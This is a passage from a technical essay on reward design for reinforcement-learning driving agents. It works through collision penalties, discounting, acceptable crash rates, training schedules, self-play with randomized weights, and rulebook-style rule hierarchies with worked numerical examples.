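The original inequality assumes that the other lane is safe. If a swerve has its own probability q of ending in a collision, it has the higher return only when

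p × (V + C) > s + q × (V + C − s)

When V and C are both 100, the swerve must lower the collision risk by about 2 percentage points to be worthwhile. When C is 10,000, a reduction of about 0.04 points is enough, so the decision depends almost entirely on how accurately the agent compares the collision risks of swerving and staying in its lane.

An agent that overlooks the danger in the other lane can make a crash much more likely by swerving. Suppose the risk of a crash is 5% if the agent brakes and 10% if it swerves, but the agent estimates the risk of swerving as zero. With V and C at 100, it calculates an expected return of 96 points for swerving and 90 for braking, so it swerves. The true expected return from swerving is 76.4 points, and the risk of a crash is twice what it would have been with braking.

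Such mistakes are likely if the agent cannot see far enough. Roach's input covered 30 metres ahead of the car and only 8 metres behind it. Traffic in the newer CARLA benchmark drives at up to 80 km/h. With Roach's input, an agent driving at 16 km/h would see a vehicle approaching from behind at 80 km/h less than half a second before it reached the car.

Jaeger and colleagues extended the agent's view to 78 metres ahead and 50 metres behind. With the same amount of training, collisions with vehicles fell by about a third. They attribute the improvement both to the wider view and to the agent's freedom to choose where it changes lanes. But an oncoming car at 80 km/h would cover the visible distance in about 3 seconds, and passing the truck takes 4 seconds, so the agent could pull out into a lane that looks empty and meet a car there.

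Sometimes the agent reacts to the danger but too slowly. In one of the rear-end crashes that Jaeger and colleagues show, a car runs a red light and the agent accelerates too slowly to get out of its way.

### Staying in the lane and crashing

If the total soft penalty for a swerve is larger than V + C, the agent scores higher by staying in its lane, even when a collision is certain. In the truck example, a lane penalty of 60 points per second would have this effect, because the 4-second detour would lose 240 points, while a crash with V and C each at 100 would lose 200.

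Khanzada and Kwon's reward comes close to this in practice. A 2-second swerve into the wrong lane loses 800 points and a collision loses 500, so the car scores higher by crashing unless the rest of the drive is worth more than 300 points.

Under the multiplied reward of Jaeger and colleagues, a safe swerve is always better than a certain crash. The reward's factors never fall below zero, so a car that swerves safely will at worst earn no further reward, while a crash subtracts a point.

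A limit on distance from the lane can keep the agent from avoiding a crash by leaving its lane, just as a large penalty can. Gao and colleagues set only small penalties for leaving the lane, but they also end the drive once the car is more than 2 metres from the centre, so staying within that distance is in effect a hard constraint. A car 1.8 metres wide has to move at least 2.15 metres from the centre to clear a 2.5-metre-wide truck in the middle of the lane, so the drive would end before the car had cleared the truck.

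Leaving the lane ends the drive, so a car at 8 m/s forfeits up to 790 discounted points, which raises the threshold to about 80%. If the drive continued, 4 seconds in the middle of the next lane would lose about 150 discounted points, and the threshold would be about 15%. To maximize its reward, the agent should stay in its lane even at a 79% risk of hitting the truck, although the paper intends the car to leave its lane when necessary.

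### Choosing between a collision and leaving the road

The car may also face a choice between two terminal events. Suppose it can brake and risk a collision, or steer off the road and end the drive for certain. Leaving the road has the higher return when

p > (V + penalty for leaving the road) ÷ (V + penalty for a collision)

Under the CARLA reward of Jaeger and colleagues, a collision carries a terminal penalty of 1 point and leaving the road carries none. Leaving the road still gives up all future reward, so with 60 points left to earn, the agent should leave only if the probability of a collision if it stays exceeds 60 ÷ 61, or about 98%. With discounting, this threshold is about 82%. When only 1 point remains, the threshold without discounting falls to 50%, so the car leaves the road more readily near its destination.

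Jaeger and colleagues show a failure in nuPlan in which the car veers off the road while trying to avoid pedestrians and hits them anyway. The pedestrians follow recorded paths and do not react to the car. The team suggests that the agent struggles with pedestrians because they are small and can change direction easily.

The order of the penalties fits this behaviour but does not fully explain it. The formula for nuPlan's survival bonus also shrinks the collision penalty, to 0.4 points. If the car has finished its route and has 5 seconds left, it can still earn 20 points by surviving, so leaving the lane gives a higher expected reward only if the chance of a collision is above 98%. Either the agent had correctly judged a collision to be almost certain, or it had misjudged the risk or the path it needed to take.

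Abouelazm and colleagues (2025) reverse the order of the penalties. Leaving the road loses 50 points, and a collision loses at most 50. The threshold is then at least 100%, so the agent should leave the road to avoid a collision only if it expects to lose more than 50 points on the rest of the drive. The road exits in their tests of the risk field were therefore probably errors, since the terminal penalties did not favor them.

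Neither order is right in every situation. Steering onto an empty verge is better than hitting a pedestrian, but hitting a parked car at low speed is better than driving onto a crowded pavement. A designer could distinguish these cases by letting the simulation run until the car stops, instead of ending it when the car leaves the road, and subtracting reward for anything the car hits.

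## Setting the size of the collision penalty

The designs described so far penalize a collision by between 1 point and tens of thousands of points. Only the penalty's size relative to the other rewards matters, because multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged. A designer can calculate the smallest penalty that makes an agent avoid a crash it can foresee, often tens or hundreds of points. Alternatively, the designer can choose an acceptable number of crashes per kilometre and calculate the penalty from that, which can give millions of points. Very large penalties make it hard for an agent to learn to drive at all, so few designers use them.

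### The smallest penalty that prevents a foreseeable crash

A crash can become unavoidable before the car touches anything. A car travelling at 12 m/s that can brake at 4 m/s² at most needs 3 seconds and 18 metres to stop. If a wall fills the road 15 metres ahead, the car will hit it whatever the agent does. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) call such states irrecoverable in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* and derive a penalty large enough that the best policy never enters one.

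In their set-up, a crashed agent stays in the crashed state for ever and loses C points at every step. Let r_max and r_min be the largest and smallest ordinary step rewards. H is the largest number of steps that can pass between the moment a crash becomes unavoidable and the crash itself. After an unsafe action, the agent can earn at most r_max for H steps before the losses begin, so its return is at most

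[r_max × (1 − γᴴ) − C × γᴴ] ÷ (1 − γ)

After a safe action, the agent can avoid crashing for ever, which earns it at least

r_min ÷ (1 − γ)

The safe action wins if the second amount is larger than the first. Rearranging gives

C > (r_max − r_min) ÷ γᴴ − r_max

Suppose the step rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount factor is 0.99 and H is 30, or 3 seconds at ten decisions a second. C must then exceed 0.35 points per step. The agent can earn at most 26 discounted points in the 30 steps before the crash. Losing 0.35 points at every step from the crash onward is equivalent to losing 0.35 ÷ 0.01, or 35 points, at the moment of the crash. Discounted over the 30 steps before it, that loss is also worth 26 points.

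A faster car needs a larger penalty because it takes longer to stop. At 30 m/s with the same brakes, H is 75 and the one-off penalty rises to about 112 points. A lower discount factor also raises the penalty, because the agent gives less weight to a future crash. With a factor of 0.9, the 3-second case needs 226 points. Negative step rewards raise it too, since the only safe option may be a long wait that loses reward at every step. If the worst ordinary step loses 1 point, the original 35-point penalty rises to 170.

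The proof assumes that each action has only one possible outcome, that H has a known upper limit, and that the designer can list the states that count as crashes. It also describes the best policy, which training may not find. To apply the result, Thomas and colleagues had the agent learn a model of how its surroundings respond and use it to predict ten steps ahead. They recalculated C from the largest and smallest rewards seen so far. In four simulated robot tasks, such as hopping without falling over, the agent committed far fewer safety violations than several existing methods, with similar returns.

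*Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran, 2024) used the same minimum for C in seven simulated robot tasks. It also reduced positive rewards whenever a learned estimate of future failure was high, and it too reported considerably fewer violations.

Other drivers make outcomes on a road uncertain, so almost every action carries some chance of a crash. Few, if any, actions are therefore safe in the sense of the proof, and the formula doesn't determine how much risk to accept.

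### A minimum for uncertain outcomes

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derived a penalty for uncertain outcomes, which they call the Minmax penalty. Their theory has no discounting, and every episode ends either at a goal or in an unsafe state. The size of the penalty is

(largest reward − smallest reward) × diameter ÷ controllability

or the size of the worst ordinary reward, if that is a bigger loss. The diameter is the longest that an episode can be expected to last, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to finish. Controllability measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely. For any two policies, it takes the state in which that chance differs most, and the smallest such difference over all pairs of policies is the controllability. It is 1 when every action has a certain outcome and falls towards 0 as chance matters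 more.

With step rewards between 0 and 1 and a diameter of 1,000 steps, the penalty is 1,000 points at a controllability of 1 and 100,000 points at 0.01. In real traffic, two sensible policies might differ by only one crash in a million drives, which would raise the penalty to a billion points.

If the penalty is larger than this, the best policy minimises the chance of a crash, however much other reward it gives up. The car would not stay parked for ever, but only because the theory assumes that an agent that never finishes loses unlimited reward, and many driving rewards do not meet this assumption.

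Calculating the diameter and controllability of a city is impractical, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues estimate the penalty during training. The software records the highest and lowest future reward that the agent has estimated for any state, and sets the penalty to the difference. If these estimates are 80 and −20, the penalty for an unsafe event is 100 points. Accidents tend to lower the estimates, so the penalty grows as accidents happen.

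They also tested fixed penalties of up to 5 points in a small grid world, where the agent had to reach a goal without falling into lava. A quarter of the time, a random move replaced the agent's chosen move. Agents with large penalties took longer to learn, while those with small penalties fell into the lava more often.

### Crashes further in the future

Discounting weakens the deterrent more the later a crash would happen. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a loss of 100 points counts as 37 points if the crash is 100 steps away, 5 points at 300 steps and 0.24 points at 600. At ten decisions a second, 600 steps take one minute, so an agent would accept a certain crash with a 100-point loss one minute from now in exchange for 0.25 points immediately.

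The discount factor applies once per decision, so its effect also depends on how often the agent decides. Knox and colleagues list the decision intervals of several designs that use a factor of 0.99. For the racing game agent of Jaritz and colleagues, which makes 30 decisions a second, a crash 10 seconds away counts at about 5% of its full penalty. For an urban driving agent from 2019 that decides every 0.4 seconds, the same crash counts at 78%. A designer who borrows a collision penalty from another paper but uses a different decision interval may end up with a much weaker or stronger deterrent.

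### How much risk a reward accepts

A designer can ask what crash rate would make it better not to drive at all, instead of asking whether the agent avoids certain crashes. Knox and colleagues calculated the undiscounted return for staying parked, crashing halfway to the destination, and arriving safely. They could do this for nine published reward functions, seven of which gave a higher return for crashing halfway than for staying parked.

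The table shows five of the nine. The two that gave the parked car the higher return come last. They are an agent for crossing junctions with a blocked view and LeTS-Drive, a planner for driving through crowds.

| Reward function | Parked | Crashes halfway | Arrives safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dosovitskiy and colleagues | 0 | 501 | 1,003 |
| Urban driving agent from 2019 | −50 | 601.5 | 1,225 |
| *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances* | 25 | 599 | 1,200 |
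| Junction agent | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 |
| LeTS-Drive | −120 | −2,342 | −31 |

The figure of −2,342 follows from LeTS-Drive's formula. Knox and colleagues print −515.71, but the crash rate they report matches the larger loss.

In the first three rows, half a drive earns hundreds of points and the crash subtracts very little. Under Dosovitskiy and colleagues' reward, a collision with full damage subtracts 0.00002 points, while ending up entirely in the other lane subtracts 2.

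To turn such returns into an acceptable crash rate, Knox and colleagues use the indifference test described earlier, with staying parked as the certain option and setting out as the gamble. Suppose a 10 km trip is worth 100 points, and the car earns them evenly along the way. Staying parked earns nothing, and a crash halfway returns 50 − C. If p is the probability of arriving safely, setting out is exactly as good as staying parked when

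p × 100 + (1 − p) × (50 − C) = 0

If the collision penalty C is 250, a trip that ends in a crash halfway scores −200 points, which two successful trips cancel. A car that crashes once for every two successful trips, or once per 25 km, therefore scores the same as one that stays parked. If C is below 50, even crashing halfway on every trip scores higher than staying parked.

Because each kilometre earns 10 points, a collision penalty of C points sets the acceptable distance between crashes at C ÷ 10 kilometres. A designer who will accept no more than one crash per million kilometres needs a penalty of 10 million points.

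By this measure, the junction agent's reward permits a crash every 0.11 km and LeTS-Drive's permits one every 1.02 km. Knox and colleagues compared these rates with estimates for American drivers, including a rough one for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds. Even LeTS-Drive's reward, the strictest of the nine, permits about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as the estimate for those teenagers.

The LeTS-Drive figure depends heavily on assumptions, such as a path length of only 40 metres and a loss of 120 points for the parked car before time runs out. If staying parked lost nothing, a car would score higher by staying parked than by arriving safely, because even a perfect drive loses 31 points. The results for the other seven depend less on such assumptions, because their crash penalties are small compared with the reward for half a drive.

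The CARLA reward of Jaeger and colleagues also fails this test, because a crash halfway through the route returns 49 points and staying parked returns none. Once the car is moving, however, a crash loses the agent the points for the rest of the route, so it still has a reason to avoid one. The test measures whether the agent should set out, and a designer could leave that decision to the company that runs the cars.

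The indifference point is also just an upper limit on the crash rate at which driving is worthwhile. An agent that can drive more safely without giving up much other reward still gets more total reward by doing so.

### Putting a price on a crash

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money, which would remove the need to choose weights by trial and error. For deaths, they point to the value of a statistical life, a figure that governments use to decide how much to spend on reducing small risks of death. The US Department of Transportation used $11.6 million in 2020.

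If the 10 km trip above is worth $20, one point is worth 20 cents. Suppose that one crash in a hundred kills someone and that deaths are the only cost. The average crash then costs $116,000, or 580,000 points, and one crash every 58,000 km would pass the indifference test. Including injuries and damage would raise the penalty, but a penalty based on average harm can still be well below the 10 million points that correspond to one crash per million kilometres.

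*Tactical Decision Making for Autonomous Trucks by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a reward for a simulated truck that subtracts the cost of electricity, the driver's time and any collision, and adds the revenue from completing the delivery. The researchers removed the penalty for changing lanes because it was not a real cost. They found that the realistic reward made learning harder, and they trained the agent in stages, starting with basic control.

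### When staying parked becomes the best policy

A large penalty can be right for a good driver and still prevent a poor one from learning. If q is the share of trips that end in a crash halfway, setting out on the 10 km trip is better than staying parked only when

C < 100 ÷ q − 50

| Trips that end in a crash | Largest penalty at which driving is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 50% | 150 |
| 20% | 450 |
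| 10% | 950 |
| 1% | 9,950 |
| 0.001% | 9,999,950 |

With a collision penalty of 10,000 points, the agent scores higher by staying parked if more than about 1% of its trips end in a crash. Agents early in training crash far more often than that. In junction tests by Abouelazm and colleagues, even the best agent crashed on almost 20% of its drives in the lightest traffic.

Stopping is the right response to the reward at that stage, but a stationary car gains no driving experience, so the agent may never improve enough for driving to become worthwhile. Designers therefore have a reason to keep the penalty small. Knox and colleagues accept that the problem is real but reject a small penalty as a permanent solution, because the penalty that keeps an inexperienced agent driving depends on its skill, which has no bearing on how bad a crash is.

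### Rare crashes and noisy learning

Suppose the collision penalty is 10 million points, and an agent that has learned to drive well crashes on one 10 km trip in 100,000. A trip without a crash returns 100 points, but the average return is about zero because the penalty also averages 100 points per trip. The standard deviation, a measure of how much returns vary from trip to trip, is about 31,600 points. To estimate the average return to within about 10 points, the agent would need about 10 million trips, of which about 100 would end in a crash.

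Training must use much smaller samples. A batch of 1,000 trips has about a 1% chance of containing a crash. The other 99% of batches contain none, so the agent learns mostly about speed and lane position from them. When a batch does contain a crash, the average return falls by about 10,000 points, which far outweighs the effect of everything else in the reward.

*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016) analyzes the size of the accident penalty for policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy according to the returns of sampled drives. In its example, ordinary drives return between −1 and 1, and an accident returns −r with probability p. Accidents contribute −p × r to the average return, so r must be at least comparable to 1 ÷ p for them to affect the average noticeably. The variance of the return is roughly p × r², which therefore grows at least as fast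 as 1 ÷ p as accidents become rarer. The agent also needs about 1 ÷ p drives on average to experience one accident.

A common way to reduce noise is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the average return, from each drive's return. According to the 2016 paper, this does not solve the problem, because the baseline is just as hard to estimate. Rescaling does not help either. Dividing every reward by 100,000 reduces the penalty to 100 points, but it also reduces the reward for a clean trip to a thousandth of a point.

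*"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) makes a similar argument and proposes learning only from critical events, such as crashes and near misses. This removes noise without biasing the result, as long as ordinary driving contributes nothing to the adjustment on average.

Simulators can also make dangerous situations more common. If crashes become 1,000 times as frequent, a penalty of 10,000 points has the same effect on the average return as 10 million did before, and the standard deviation falls from about 31,600 to about 1,000. But once the car is in a dangerous situation, the agent weighs the smaller penalty against the reward it would lose by braking or swerving, so it may take a risk it would have avoided with the larger penalty.

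### Raising the penalty during training

Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it, as the agent improves, to the value that expresses the intended risk tolerance. The early values are temporary, so they do not change which policy is best under the final reward. If an agent crashes on 10% of its trips, as in the table above, the designer could start with a penalty below 950 points and raise it to nearly 10,000 once the crash rate falls to 1%.

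*MILER* (2026) uses a schedule of this kind. It builds on the training code of Jaeger and colleagues but starts with weaker penalties for collisions, unsafe speeds and jerky driving. It then raises them linearly over the first 2% of training, partly to keep the agent from learning to stand still.

The schedule in *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) raises the penalties for collisions and leaving the road while reducing the reward for progress:

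penalty multiplier = 1 + (λ − 1) × ρ

progress multiplier = 1 − ρ

Here ρ (rho) rises from 0 to 1 over the schedule, and λ (lambda) is the final penalty multiplier. If λ were 5, penalties at the halfway point would count three times as much as at the start and progress half as much, so a collision would weigh six times as heavily against progress. By the end, the agent earns nothing for progress but still earns a reward for reaching its goal.

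Saleem and Kim changed the balance in the opposite direction. Their crash penalty stays at 60 points in all five stages of training, while the reward for reaching the goal rises from 75 points on the shortest routes to 1,560 on the longest. The penalty falls from 80% of the goal reward to about 4%, though a crash also forfeits the larger goal reward. They made the later stages stricter by ending drives sooner. A drive ends after the car has been on the sidewalk for 2.25 seconds in the second stage, but after only 0.7 seconds in the last.

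The agent reached the goal in all 20 test drives recorded during the last stage, on roads with no other traffic. The penalty for running a red light was 8 points, and the fully trained agent ran 347 of the 986 red lights it met. The small penalty may have contributed to these violations, but the experiment did not test other values.

Any schedule has to match the pace of learning. Saleem and Kim moved to the next stage after a fixed number of steps, whether or not the agent had mastered the previous one. If a collision penalty rises faster than the crash rate falls, the agent may go back to standing still. Some methods avoid a fixed schedule by adjusting a multiplier according to how often the agent breaks a constraint.

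A better starting policy can also reduce the problem. In *Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic* (2021), agents that had first learned in easier traffic averaged up to 22 m/s in heavy traffic, compared with 18 m/s for agents that started from scratch. The paper also tested five collision weights in medium traffic. The collision rate was 0.1 with one weight and zero with the other four, so choosing a larger weight among those four could not lower the measured rate.

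### Training with many penalties at once

A designer can also vary the penalty between agents instead of over time, and give each agent its own value as an input. The 2025 system GIGAFLOW made this approach prominent. It uses self-play, in which a single network drives all the vehicles in a simulation. Each vehicle receives its own random reward weights at the start of every episode. The network learns to drive under each set of weights, and after training the designer picks the set to use.

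The method is mainly meant to produce varied traffic, with both reckless and cautious drivers. It may also reduce freezing, because vehicles with low penalties have less reason to stand still and so keep producing driving experience for the shared network to learn from.

Two successors use modest penalties. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a random amount between 0 and 3 points for a collision, plus a tenth of the car's speed in metres per second, and gives 1 point for reaching the goal. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) sets the penalty to a random coefficient between 0 and 1, multiplied by 1 + 0.1 × speed. A collision ends the drive only if the coefficient is at least 0.5, so agents with lower values can keep collecting reward after they crash.

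In the second design, a crash at 10 m/s subtracts at most 2 points. The car earns 0.25 points for each waypoint it reaches, and waypoints are about 5 seconds apart at the speed limit. This maximum penalty therefore cancels the reward from about 40 seconds of driving at the speed limit.

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* describes another version, which also draws reward weights at random during training and holds them constant afterwards. In this version, a vehicle that crashes, leaves the road or runs a red light stops where it is and becomes an obstacle for the others.

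Distelzweig and colleagues measured the effect of the penalty by changing it after training, with the other weights fixed, and testing the agent in 1,000 scenarios with dense, interactive traffic. The agent caused a collision in 3.7% of scenarios when the random part of the penalty was set to 3 points, and in 4.9% when it was set to 0.3 points. This is a small change for a tenfold cut, and chance may account for some of it.

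The speed term explains part of the result. It adds 0.9 points at the agent's average speed of about 9 m/s, so the total penalty fell only from 3.9 to 1.2. Switching off the penalty for a time to collision below 3 seconds had almost the same effect, raising the collision rate by 1.1 percentage points.

The behaviour of other vehicles made a much larger difference. Distelzweig and colleagues also trained an agent by self-play with a fixed collision penalty. The agent caused collisions in 0.5% of the scenarios when copies of itself drove the other vehicles, 4% when simple rules drove them, and 21.2% when they replayed recordings. A larger penalty cannot teach an agent to handle behaviour it never meets in training. A second agent, with six times the fixed penalty and additional terms for comfort and lane position, showed an even wider gap between its results with copies of itself and its results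 with rule-driven traffic.

The best results with random penalties required extensive training. GIGAFLOW trained for ten days and covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. Sisask and colleagues report that it then drove more than 3 million kilometres in self-play between incidents in which a car crashed or left the road. If its penalties were similar to those of its successors, the agent became far safer than the indifference test requires. This is possible when the agent trains extensively and gives up little reward by avoiding crashes.

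Sisask and colleagues trained smaller networks on one GPU for eight to ten days and set nearly every reward weight to its maximum for testing. On one set of CARLA routes, the network that avoided collisions better had a driving score of 29, compared with 93 for GIGAFLOW. It hit other vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as GIGAFLOW did, but lost most of its points for running red lights and stop signs and leaving the road.

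## Ranking the rules instead of weighing them

With any finite collision penalty, enough progress or comfort can outweigh some risk of a crash. A rule hierarchy is meant to prevent this trade-off. The designer ranks the driving rules by importance, and the car never sacrifices a higher rule for a lower one, however large the gain.

### Rulebooks

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues introduced the rulebook, an influential form of rule hierarchy, in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). They used it on nuTonomy's self-driving cars. nuTonomy is a company owned by Aptiv.

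Each rule in a rulebook is a function that scores a complete outcome, including the movements of other road users. A score of 0 means full compliance, and higher scores mean worse violations. The degree of violation matters because the car will sometimes have to break a rule. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring speeding by the time spent over the limit, and collisions with people by the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies.

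One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more severely, there is a higher-ranked rule that it breaks less severely. When the rules form a single ranked list, the car compares its options on the top rule and moves to the next only if they tie.

Suppose a car is approaching an obstacle too fast to stop. It will hit the obstacle if it stays in its lane, but it can avoid a collision by crossing a double line. The collision rule ranks above the line rule, so the car crosses the line. The size of the lane violation doesn't affect this choice, unlike in the inequality for swerving, which weighed the collision risk against the penalty for leaving the lane.

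Suppose an oncoming vehicle occupies the other lane, so both options end in a collision. Censi and colleagues split the collision rule in two and give avoiding collisions that are the car's fault priority over avoiding those caused by someone else. They tested this with the planner for a Renault Zoe travelling at 9.5 m/s. Two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and moved towards the car at 1 m/s. With braking limited to 3.5 m/s², the car needed 12.9 metres to stop.

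With a single collision rule, the planner swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path left more room to brake. With the split rule, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving on the wrong side. It therefore chose a faster impact to avoid being at fault. Under a strict ranking, it would choose a very violent collision caused by someone else over even the slightest bump that it caused itself. Censi and colleagues argue that regulators should set such priorities after public debate, instead of leaving them to engineers.

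A rulebook can also leave some rules unranked. When a car passes a parked vehicle, it can squeeze by within its lane or cross the lane boundary to leave more room. If the designer has not ranked clearance against lane keeping, neither option ranks above the other and the planner may choose either. Adding that ranking determines the choice. In tests, the car crossed the boundary when clearance ranked higher and stayed in its lane when lane keeping did.

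The nuTonomy cars used about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering Massachusetts or Singapore completely would take about 200 rules in about a dozen priority groups. Some of these rules would rarely apply, such as the one against scaring farm animals.

### Turning a ranking into one number

Planning with a ranked list can be slow. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that first looks for a way to satisfy every rule. If there is none, it relaxes the least important group of rules and tries again, working upwards until it finds a solution. With N rules, a planner may have to solve as many as 2ᴺ problems.

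Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, avoid this by turning the ranking into a single reward:

reward = aᴺ × (rule 1 kept) + aᴺ⁻¹ × (rule 2 kept) + … + a × (rule N kept) + average margin

Each bracket is 1 if the plan satisfies the rule and 0 if it does not. The margin measures by how much the plan satisfies or violates a rule, and the average margin over all rules ranks plans that satisfy the same rules.

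The base, a, determines whether the order holds. With three rules and a base of 2, the rules are worth 8, 4 and 2 points, so the top rule is worth more than the other two together. The same is true for any number of rules, because each power of 2 is larger than the sum of all the smaller ones. With a base of 1.5, the top rule is worth about 3.4 points and the other two add up to 3.75, so a plan could score higher by breaking the most important rule. The proof by Veer and colleagues requires a base slightly above 2, to leave room for the average margin, and they use 2.01.

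For ordinary roads, they rank six rules:

| Rank | Rule | Points for keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No collision | 65.9 |
| 2 | Do not cross a solid line | 32.8 |
| 3 | Do not cross a dashed line | 16.3 |
| 4 | End the plan aligned with the lane | 8.1 |
| 5 | Drive at 2 m/s or more | 4.0 |
| 6 | Drive at 15 m/s or less | 2.0 |

The planner was tested in four simulated scenarios with a stationary vehicle ahead. In the first, the car was going too fast to stop, but the left lane had a gap, so the car crossed the dashed line. In the second, another vehicle filled that gap, so the car crossed the solid line and passed on the shoulder. In the third, the left lane was still occupied, but the car was going slowly enough to stop, so it stopped and broke only the minimum-speed rule. In the last, the stationary vehicle blocked only part of the lane, and the car passed without breaking any rule.

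The planner used the same weights throughout and took less than a tenth of a second per plan. However, Veer and colleagues gave it the future movements of the other vehicles, which a real car would have to predict.

The third scenario also shows how much the car's behavior depends on the order of the rules. Stopping loses 4.0 points and crossing the dashed line loses 16.3, so the car would keep waiting even after the left lane cleared. With these rules, the car in the truck example would never go around the truck if it could stop safely. Censi and colleagues avoid this in their parked-vehicle example by ranking a rule against being blocked above lane keeping.

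### Paying the weights at every step

Veer and colleagues score each plan once. If an agent instead collects reward at every step, small rewards can add up and reverse the ranking.

Abouelazm and colleagues modelled their 2025 reward on a rulebook. Progress and risk have a weight of 1, lane position and speed 0.25, and comfort 0.0625, so each level has a quarter of the weight of the one above. Within a single step, a full point at the top level outweighs the lower levels combined, which add up to at most 0.31. But if the car gives up 1 point at the top level in one step and gains the full 0.25 at the next level in each of five steps, its total reward rises by 0.25.

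Abouelazm and colleagues rank traffic rules above progress, but their weights do not reflect this. Breaking a traffic rule subtracts 1 point per step and driving at top speed adds 1, so a car that runs a red light at top speed gets a net reward of zero from these two terms. Rulebooks often rank progress last, but Abouelazm and colleagues deliberately did not, because an agent with very little reward for progress may learn to stay parked.

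Larger ratios can preserve the order if the rules are pass-or-fail. Over a drive of T steps, each lower level can contribute up to T times its weight, so each weight must be at least T + 1 times the one below. For a plan scored once, T is 1 and the ratio is 2, as before. For a drive of 1,000 steps, the ratio is 1,001, and with four levels the top weight is about a billion times the bottom one. Weights this large make learning noisy, as very large collision penalties do. If violations are scored by severity, even these weights are not enough, because a small enough violation of the top rule is still penalized less than a large violation of a lower one.

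### Why a strict ranking keeps the car parked

The main objection to strict ranking is that if avoiding collisions ranks first, any reduction in the probability of a crash outranks all progress, even a reduction from one in a million to one in two million. A car is less likely to crash if it stays parked than if it drives, so it should never set out. If it had to drive, it would choose the safest speed, however slow. Lower rules would matter only when two plans had exactly the same crash risk, which is rare when the risks are estimates.

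The same problem appears in utility theory, the mathematical study of preferences between uncertain outcomes. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gives four conditions under which a person's preferences amount to maximising the average of a single number. One of these conditions, continuity, requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

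Let A be arriving on time, B arriving ten minutes late and C a fatal crash. Continuity requires some probability of a crash, perhaps a tiny one, at which risking the crash to arrive on time is exactly as good as being late for certain. A strict ranking has no such probability, because trying to arrive on time is better than being late if the crash risk is zero and worse if the risk is any higher.

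No finite reward can represent a strict ranking over risky choices. Suppose arriving on time is worth 1 point more than arriving late, and a crash scores 10 million points less than arriving on time. A crash risk of one in 20 million lowers the expected score by only half a point, so the agent takes that risk to arrive on time. A larger penalty lowers the risk it will accept, but never to zero. Veer and colleagues could use finite weights because their planner treated the outcome of each plan as certain.

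Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, state the strict position as an axiom called Safety First, under which any chance of the unsafe outcome makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative. They show that the axiom violates continuity, and build on Melvin Hausner's 1954 theorem that preferences without continuity can still be represented by a list of numbers compared in order. With one kind of unsafe outcome, two numbers are enough. The agent first maximises the probability of staying safe and uses expected reward only to break ties.

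An agent can follow such a ranking consistently, but few people would want it in a car, because anyone who drives to work accepts a small risk of a fatal crash to get there.

### Thresholds and slack

A designer can keep the ranking but ignore risks that are small enough. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, gives each rule its own threshold and scores only the excess:

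score = max(risk − threshold, 0)

Suppose the threshold for collisions is one in a million trips. Plans with risks of one in two million and one in ten million both score zero, so the car uses the next rule to choose between them. A plan with a risk of one in 500,000 ranks below both. If every plan exceeds the threshold, the car takes the least risky one.

The designer can also choose how to measure the risk of breaking each rule, for example as the average violation, the worst case, or the average over the worst few per cent of outcomes. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) adds an algorithm for finding the best policy when the designer can evaluate these risks but has no formula for them.

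Someone still has to choose the threshold, but it sets the acceptable risk directly, whereas the risk that a collision penalty permits depends on every other reward. The drawback is that priorities change abruptly at the threshold. Even the smallest reduction in risk outranks all progress when the risk is just above the threshold, but a safer plan gets no credit once the risk is just below it. A designer could partly restore that credit by adding another collision rule, without a threshold, at the bottom of the list.

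Lexicographic reinforcement learning applies a ranking during training. The agent learns a separate estimate of future return for each rule and compares actions on one estimate at a time. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), which is not about driving, uses a strict version that minimises expected violations first and maximises ordinary reward last. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), a driving paper that shares its main title with the work of Shakerinava and colleagues, ranks safety first, followed by risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort.

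Other versions allow slack, so an action passes the first comparison if it is nearly as good as the best one. Shakerinava and colleagues cite a 2015 algorithm by Wray and colleagues that relies on slack to guarantee that learning converges. The table applies the idea to the stopped truck, using invented crash risks.

| Action | Crash risk | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the truck | 0.01% | 0 |
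| Go around slowly | 0.03% | 94 |
| Go around quickly | 0.50% | 96 |

A strict agent waits. If the agent is allowed a slack of 0.05 percentage points, waiting and going around slowly both pass the first comparison, and it goes around slowly because that earns more reward.

Slack can make preferences circular. Suppose three plans have crash risks of 0.01%, 0.05% and 0.09%, and the riskier plans earn more reward. With the same slack, the second plan beats the first and the third beats the second, but the first beats the third because their risks differ by 0.08 percentage points, which is more than the slack. A fixed threshold avoids this, and Wongpiromsarn proves that risk-aware rulebooks never produce such cycles.

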